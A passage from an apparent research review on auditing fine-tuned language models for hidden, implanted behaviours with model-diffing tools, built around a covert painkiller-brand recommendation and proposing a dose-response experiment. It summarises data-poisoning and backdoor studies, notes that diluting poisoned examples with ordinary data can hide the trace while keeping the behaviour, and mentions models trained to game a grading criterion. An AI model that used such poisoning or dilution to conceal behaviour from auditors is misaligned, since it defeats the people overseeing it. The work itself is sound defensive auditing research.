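At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the one real latent is among about 20 false ones. Some methods do much worse. The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma falsely labelled about 2,100 of its 73,728 latents as chat-only, or nearly 3%. A larger dictionary also produces more false latents at the same rate. The largest that Kassem and colleagues used had 114,000 latents and would produce about 114 false ones at 0.1%, although an auditor might need a dictionary of that size to represent a rare concept at all.

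The identical-model test gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but only for identical models. None of the roughly 16,000 non-shared latents reached 0.525, so if the latents are independent, the true rate is probably below 0.02%. The same calculation after harmless fine-tuning would be much more useful to an auditor.

Reading only the top three latents, as Kassem and colleagues do, limits the number of false alarms to three, but it misses the target latent if other changes from training fill those three places. Steering can shorten a longer list. If 5% of false latents passed a steering test, only one of the 20 would remain. But the auditor does not know which behaviour to expect, so a latent for a real change other than the target, such as the company's new tone, could also pass by changing the answers consistently.

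Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the work on unrelated models, warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of latents unique to a model, few of which may correspond to a meaningful risk. This count is not evidence that the models differ, because in this design the researchers choose it in advance. Reserving 5% of 131,072 latents for each model gives about 6,550 per model, even if the two models are identical. In that case, the two reserved sets could contain copies of the same concepts.

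An auditor could train the tool several times and keep only the latents that reappear. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports five runs, which varied the random seed and the number of reserved latents. A latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four of them, and latents for narrower political topics appeared in two or three. Requiring a latent to appear in both of two runs would remove many that arise by chance in a single run, but a real latent that appears in half of all runs would pass this test only a quarter of the time. The test would also keep the latents for the company's intended changes, which should reappear in most runs. To remove those, the auditor needs a model trained without the odd examples.

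## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

A limited search found no study that trains crosscoders or difference SAEs on a series of models taught the same behaviour with different numbers of examples. Kumar tested his backdoor at only one proportion, 40% of the training data, and the model organisms that learned false facts were all trained on 40,000 documents. It is not yet known how few examples are too few for either tool to work. The nearest evidence comes from studies that vary the number of examples but measure only behaviour, and from one paper that tracks how the average activation difference shrinks.

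### How few examples change behaviour

A few hundred documents can teach a model a backdoor, even in a very large training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

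The same held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that include a trigger, and mixed these backdoor examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary ones. How often the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of backdoor examples, and a hundredfold increase in ordinary data made little difference. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the 50 painkiller examples just because they are 0.05% of the data.

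The 50 painkiller answers may still be too few. If each has 100 tokens, together they contain 5,000, about one eighty-fourth as many as the 250 documents contained. A fixed trigger phrase is also easier to learn than a subject that users describe in many different ways. For every backdoor example in the fine-tuning experiment, the model also saw a harmful request without the trigger, along with a refusal. The painkiller data include no deliberate contrast of this kind.

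Later training can also weaken what a model learned. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switches the output to German gradually weakened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model after pre-training on 100 billion tokens and several later training stages. With 0.01% or 0.0005% of the corpus poisoned, the planted behaviour appeared after the last stage on at most 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and 0% without it. If these poisoning rates are shares of tokens, the lower one amounts to 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents above. The two studies planted different behaviours, and the lower doses had only one training run each, so the later stages may not fully explain the weak result.

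### When clean data strengthens a small dose

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding ordinary data can strengthen a behaviour that a model learns from few examples. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists, sometimes together with lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, and asked each copy everyday questions.

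| Lists for Michael | Clean lists | Share for Michael | German answers when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | at most 4.0% |

When every example contains both a number list and the name Michael, the model could associate German with either one. An association with number lists has little effect on ordinary conversation. Clean lists for other users separate the two, because they show that lists without the name Michael don't come from the German teacher. Extra training steps don't explain the result, since copies trained on only the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture never answered in German. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all prompts.

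They offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. The share of the trait that carries over to questions mentioning Michael is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of odd examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean ones resemble the odd ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values they chose for illustration ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 odd examples alone give $L = 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises this to 0.76. With 50 odd examples, $L$ stays near 0.03 however many clean ones are added.

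Those numbers do not predict what would happen with painkillers, but the real experiments also had a minimum. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of the odd lists, and training went through them up to ten times. The effect also occurs with other kinds of data. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 970 examples and varied the share that were odd. The odd examples were answers that game a grading criterion, given under a system prompt that asks for this. When all the examples were odd, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% were odd and the clean examples were closely matching tasks, the figure was 15.7%. It was 9.7% when the clean examples were general instructions instead, and 6.0% when they were maths problems.

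The company's dataset probably contains many ordinary medical questions, which might provide a helpful contrast to the painkiller examples. But Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data weakened the effect again once the average training batch contained less than one odd example. At 32 examples per batch, only about one batch in 62 would contain a painkiller example. The ordinary data could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect, and we can't infer what 50 examples do in a large dataset from a model trained on those 50 alone.

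### How activation traces fade

Behaviour is only half of the question. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* comes closest to measuring the other half, because it varies the amount and mix of training data and then inspects the model's activations. It uses the Activation Difference Lens, which here averages the differences over $N = 10{,}000$ web texts at each of the first five token positions $j$, in the middle layer:

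$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\mathrm{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)\right)$$

The researchers turn this average into words in two ways. They convert it directly into word probabilities with the logit lens, or they insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and read the model's output. In narrowly fine-tuned models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words from the prompt method were relevant to the training subject. Adding the average to the model's activations also made the model write text similar to its training data.

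Averaging preserves a change that is the same on every text and shrinks one that occurs on only a few. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by 0.05 towards cakes, the average shift is 0.05. If it shifts activations by 1.00 but only on one web text in 10,000, the average shift is 0.0001. The lens is therefore very sensitive to a constant shift but barely detects a change confined to texts about headaches. A crosscoder or difference SAE can, at least in principle, give a rare change its own latent.

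The researchers tested whether the constant shift helps the model fit its training data. They replaced the fine-tuned activation with the base activation only along the direction of the shift. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them. These results support their view that the shift is a form of overfitting to a single subject.

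If so, mixing in other subjects should reduce it. The researchers fine-tuned on 40,000 false-fact documents mixed with different amounts of web text.

| Web texts added | Share of false-fact documents | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | clearly readable |
| 4,000 | 91% | much weaker, and down to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 40,000 | 50% | no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5 |
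| 80,000 | 33% | steering close to the baseline in all three models |

The models also learned the false facts less well as the share fell, most noticeably in Llama. This weaker learning may explain part of the fading of the trace. The same problem arose when the researchers reduced the number of documents instead. In Qwen3 1.7B, training on fewer documents about cakes or the Kansas vote weakened both the trace and the model's belief in the false claims. Neither experiment compares models that hold the belief equally strongly and differ only in the share or number of these documents in their training.

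The bad-advice models are more informative. When the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, the trace weakened, while misaligned answers became only slightly less common. This suggests a trace can fade faster than the behaviour, although the two measurements have no common scale. The subject of the bad advice affected the models' behaviour far more than the mixing did. An agent that used the weakened trace still outperformed one that could send 50 prompts to both models but had no access to activations.

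The order of training also matters. When the researchers compared some false-fact models with the original base model, the difference also included all of the chat training, yet the agent did about as well as before. A narrow stage at the end of training can therefore stand out against everything that came earlier. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace, and the painkiller examples are scattered through a dataset like the one used for chat training.

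In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor depended on the number of examples and hardly on their share of the training data. In the false-fact models, the trace depended on the examples' share even when their number stayed at 40,000. If both patterns hold for the same behaviour, a company that adds more ordinary data would make the behaviour harder to find without weakening it. Testing whether they do is the most important next experiment, because the two results come from different behaviours and models. A crosscoder might also find the behaviour more reliably than the lens, which measures only the constant part of a change.

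### Comparing what the two models write

The auditor could also compare the two models' answers without looking at activations. If a behaviour appears in a share $r$ of answers, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ answers is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/r$. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor needs about 90 answers if it appears once in 30, and about 30,000 if it appears once in 10,000. The auditor would also have to notice it, and one mention of a painkiller brand in 30,000 answers would look ordinary.

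Aranguri and McGrath reduce the number of answers needed by exaggerating the difference between the models. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), they take the scores that each model gives to every possible next token, known as logits, and generate text from

$$\text{logits}_{\mathrm{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\mathrm{after}} - \text{logits}_{\mathrm{before}})$$

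where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose the model has to choose between our brand and another one, and training raised the probability of our brand from 1% to 2%. With $\alpha = 1$ it becomes about 4%, and with $\alpha = 5$ about 41%. The exaggeration applies to every token, so small shifts can add up over a whole answer.

Their main test is one of the few that vary the share of bad data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. With 5% bad advice, one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. By the rule above, the auditor would need about 90 answers instead of 30,000. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the share of bad advice was small.

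Amplified rates don't measure how common a behaviour really is. Goodfire also applied the method to OLMo 2 1B early in a stage of reinforcement learning. After 5% of that stage, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary samples, while the amplified version complied once in 25. The finished model complied once in 100, so amplification revealed a real change early but exaggerated its eventual size. It would also exaggerate the intended changes to the painkiller model, and the auditor would still need a prompt where the brand could plausibly come up. The 5% of the stage completed in the OLMo test is also 100 times the painkiller share.

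*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a similar way to amplify logit differences, and a second method that keeps only the dominant direction of the change in a model's weights. The second method suits cases where the implanted behaviour dominates the fine-tuning. In the painkiller model, the dominant direction would more likely represent the company's intended changes, so the method could discard the painkiller change.

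Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 logged user prompts to both models in a pair and compared two methods for finding differences in the answers. In one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs and then summarises the recurring differences. In the other, a separate model with an SAE processes the answers, and the researchers look for latents that are active more often on one model's answers. This SAE is applied to finished text, so it is not a difference SAE. The two methods' findings were about equally accurate and interesting, but the language model's descriptions were more general.

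Both methods found the harmful advice in a model trained on risky financial advice. The difference appeared in 17 of 500 new pairs of answers (3.4%), always in the right direction. At a rate of one in 1,000, the original prompts would probably have produced about one case, too few for a method that looks for recurring differences. Neither method found the hidden behaviour of a second model, which was trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model never stated this assumption on those prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. They also note that their evaluation scores only the differences a method reports and cannot count the ones it misses.

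An agent that writes its own prompts depends less on a fixed set of prompts. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that questions both models for up to ten rounds and then reports any difference it has confirmed. It rarely reported a difference between identical models. The researchers also tested it by giving one model a hidden instruction, such as answering in French, that applied only when the prompt met some condition. Some conditions held for all 50 of the agent's starting prompts, and one, that the prompt contained a spelling error, held for none. The agent often found the behaviour but was worse at identifying the condition that triggered it.

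This agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender. It correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind suspects that such side effects are more noticeable than the behaviour that researchers meant to teach.

### A dose-response experiment

To find the number of examples below which a crosscoder or difference SAE fails to detect a behaviour, a researcher has to vary the number of examples of that behaviour and keep everything else the same. For the painkiller example, the researcher could train each copy of a base model for one pass over 100,000 conversations, with 0, 10, 50, 250 or 1,000 of them recommending the brand for a headache. Each of these replaces an ordinary conversation, so the length of training stays the same. Every run uses a different random selection of painkiller examples and a different order, because the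 result might otherwise depend on one unusually effective example.

At each dose above zero, the researcher also trains matched clean copies on the same headache questions, with answers that name no brand. This is the strictest of the controls described earlier. If every dataset instead contained 1,000 headache conversations and only the number naming the brand changed, then at a dose of 10 the other 990 would teach the model to answer without naming it. The experiment would then measure the effect of competing examples instead of the effect of a small dose.

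The behavioural test could use one answer to each of 1,000 new headache questions. If the brand appears in 2% of answers from clean copies and 4% of answers from a taught copy, the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so a test of this size can detect fairly small effects. The researcher should also record the probability of the brand at the point where an answer names a medicine, since this can rise before the answers change noticeably. Comparing activations on the same questions shows how far each copy's activations have moved from the base model's.

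Every copy needs its own crosscoder and difference SAE, trained with the same settings. Each tool should run on two diffing corpora, one of general text and one of general text plus about 10,000 tokens of headache conversations. If a tool fails only on the first, the problem is that headache conversations are too rare in that corpus. If it fails on both, adding that much relevant text did not solve the problem.

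The researcher fixes the ranking rule before seeing the results. For a crosscoder, the rule can be to rank latents by relative decoder norm and keep the top ten, whatever their values. For a difference SAE, ranking latents by their maximum activation on any token may be better, because ranking by average activation would put latents that rarely activate last. Someone who knows neither the behaviour nor the number of training examples describes the top ten latents from each copy of the model, in random order. A second person, who knows the behaviour but not the number of examples, scores how closely the best description matches the behaviour.

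This design changes both the number of examples and their share of the training data, because the total is always 100,000. A smaller second experiment could keep 250 painkiller examples and use totals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, giving shares of 25%, 2.5% and 0.25%. Training length would then differ between totals, so each total needs its own clean copies. If the detection rate falls as the share shrinks but the behaviour stays equally strong, a smaller share makes a behaviour harder to find.

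### How many runs the experiment needs

A single failure is weak evidence about a tool's detection rate. If a tool finds the behaviour in a share $p$ of models, the chance that it fails on ten models in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about 26%, so after ten failures the true detection rate could still be as high as 26%.

| Independent runs, no detections | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
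|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Only separately fine-tuned models count as independent runs here. Training ten crosscoders on one fine-tuned model shows how much the crosscoder varies, but not whether the result would hold for another fine-tuned model. The upper bound on the detection rate also excludes models that did not learn the behaviour. If only four of ten models learned it from 50 examples, and the tool found it in none of those four, the upper bound is 53%.

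A few detections can also occur by chance. Suppose a taught copy counts as detected if it scores higher than all of 19 clean copies at the same dose, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% per copy. With ten taught copies and no signal, at least one would be detected 34% of the time, at least two 11%, and at least three 3%. Three detections in ten would therefore be reasonable evidence that the tool responds to the brand and not to headaches in general.

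Ten taught copies are enough to recognise a tool that works fairly often, but not one that works occasionally. The experiment has a 95% chance of producing at least three detections if the tool's true detection rate is 50%, but only a 32% chance if the rate is 20%. Researchers who want to recognise tools with rates that low need more copies.

The full design needs 29 copies at each of the four doses above zero and perhaps ten at zero, or 126 in total. Kassem and colleagues used 200 million training tokens for each crosscoder. At that rate, testing one tool on one corpus would require processing about 25 billion tokens. Starting with the 29 copies at a dose of 1,000 could avoid much of this processing. If the tool fails on those copies even though they learned the behaviour, there is little reason to test it at a dose of 50.

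### Reading the results

The behavioural and internal tests can agree or disagree at any dose.

| Behaviour | Internal result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Found more often than in clean copies | The tool works at this dose |
| Learned | Not found | The tool misses the behaviour |
| Not learned | Found more often than in clean copies | The model changed internally, but too little to change its answers |
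| Not learned | Not found | No evidence about the tool |

The researcher can narrow down the cause of a miss with the labels that were hidden during the ranking. If the taught copies' activations on headache questions differ from the clean copies' no more than the clean copies' differ from one another, the change may be too small at that layer, and another layer might show it. If they differ more than that, the researcher can score every latent in the dictionary against headache questions, much as Kumar did with his trigger. If a latent stands out in taught copies but not in clean ones, the dictionary represents the change but the ranking rule ranked it too low, and a better rule might be enough. If no latent stands out, the dictionary never learned the change, and the results on the enriched corpus show whether more relevant text would help.

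If the tool finds a latent in copies that seem not to have learned the behaviour, the researcher can next check the recorded brand probabilities. A rise from 2.0% to 2.5% could be real but would be hard to see in 1,000 answers. Amplifying the difference between the two models might make it easier to see, provided the researcher amplifies the clean copies in the same way. If neither the probabilities nor the amplified answers differ from those of clean copies, the latent may reflect a change in how the model represents the subject that doesn't affect its advice.

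Results for one behaviour and one training method may not carry over to others, as Szablewski and colleagues found with other detection methods. A limit of 250 examples, for instance, might apply only to the behaviour involving painkillers. The researcher should therefore plot the detection rate against the strength of the behaviour as well as against the number of training examples, and repeat the experiment with at least one different kind of behaviour, such as a false fact.
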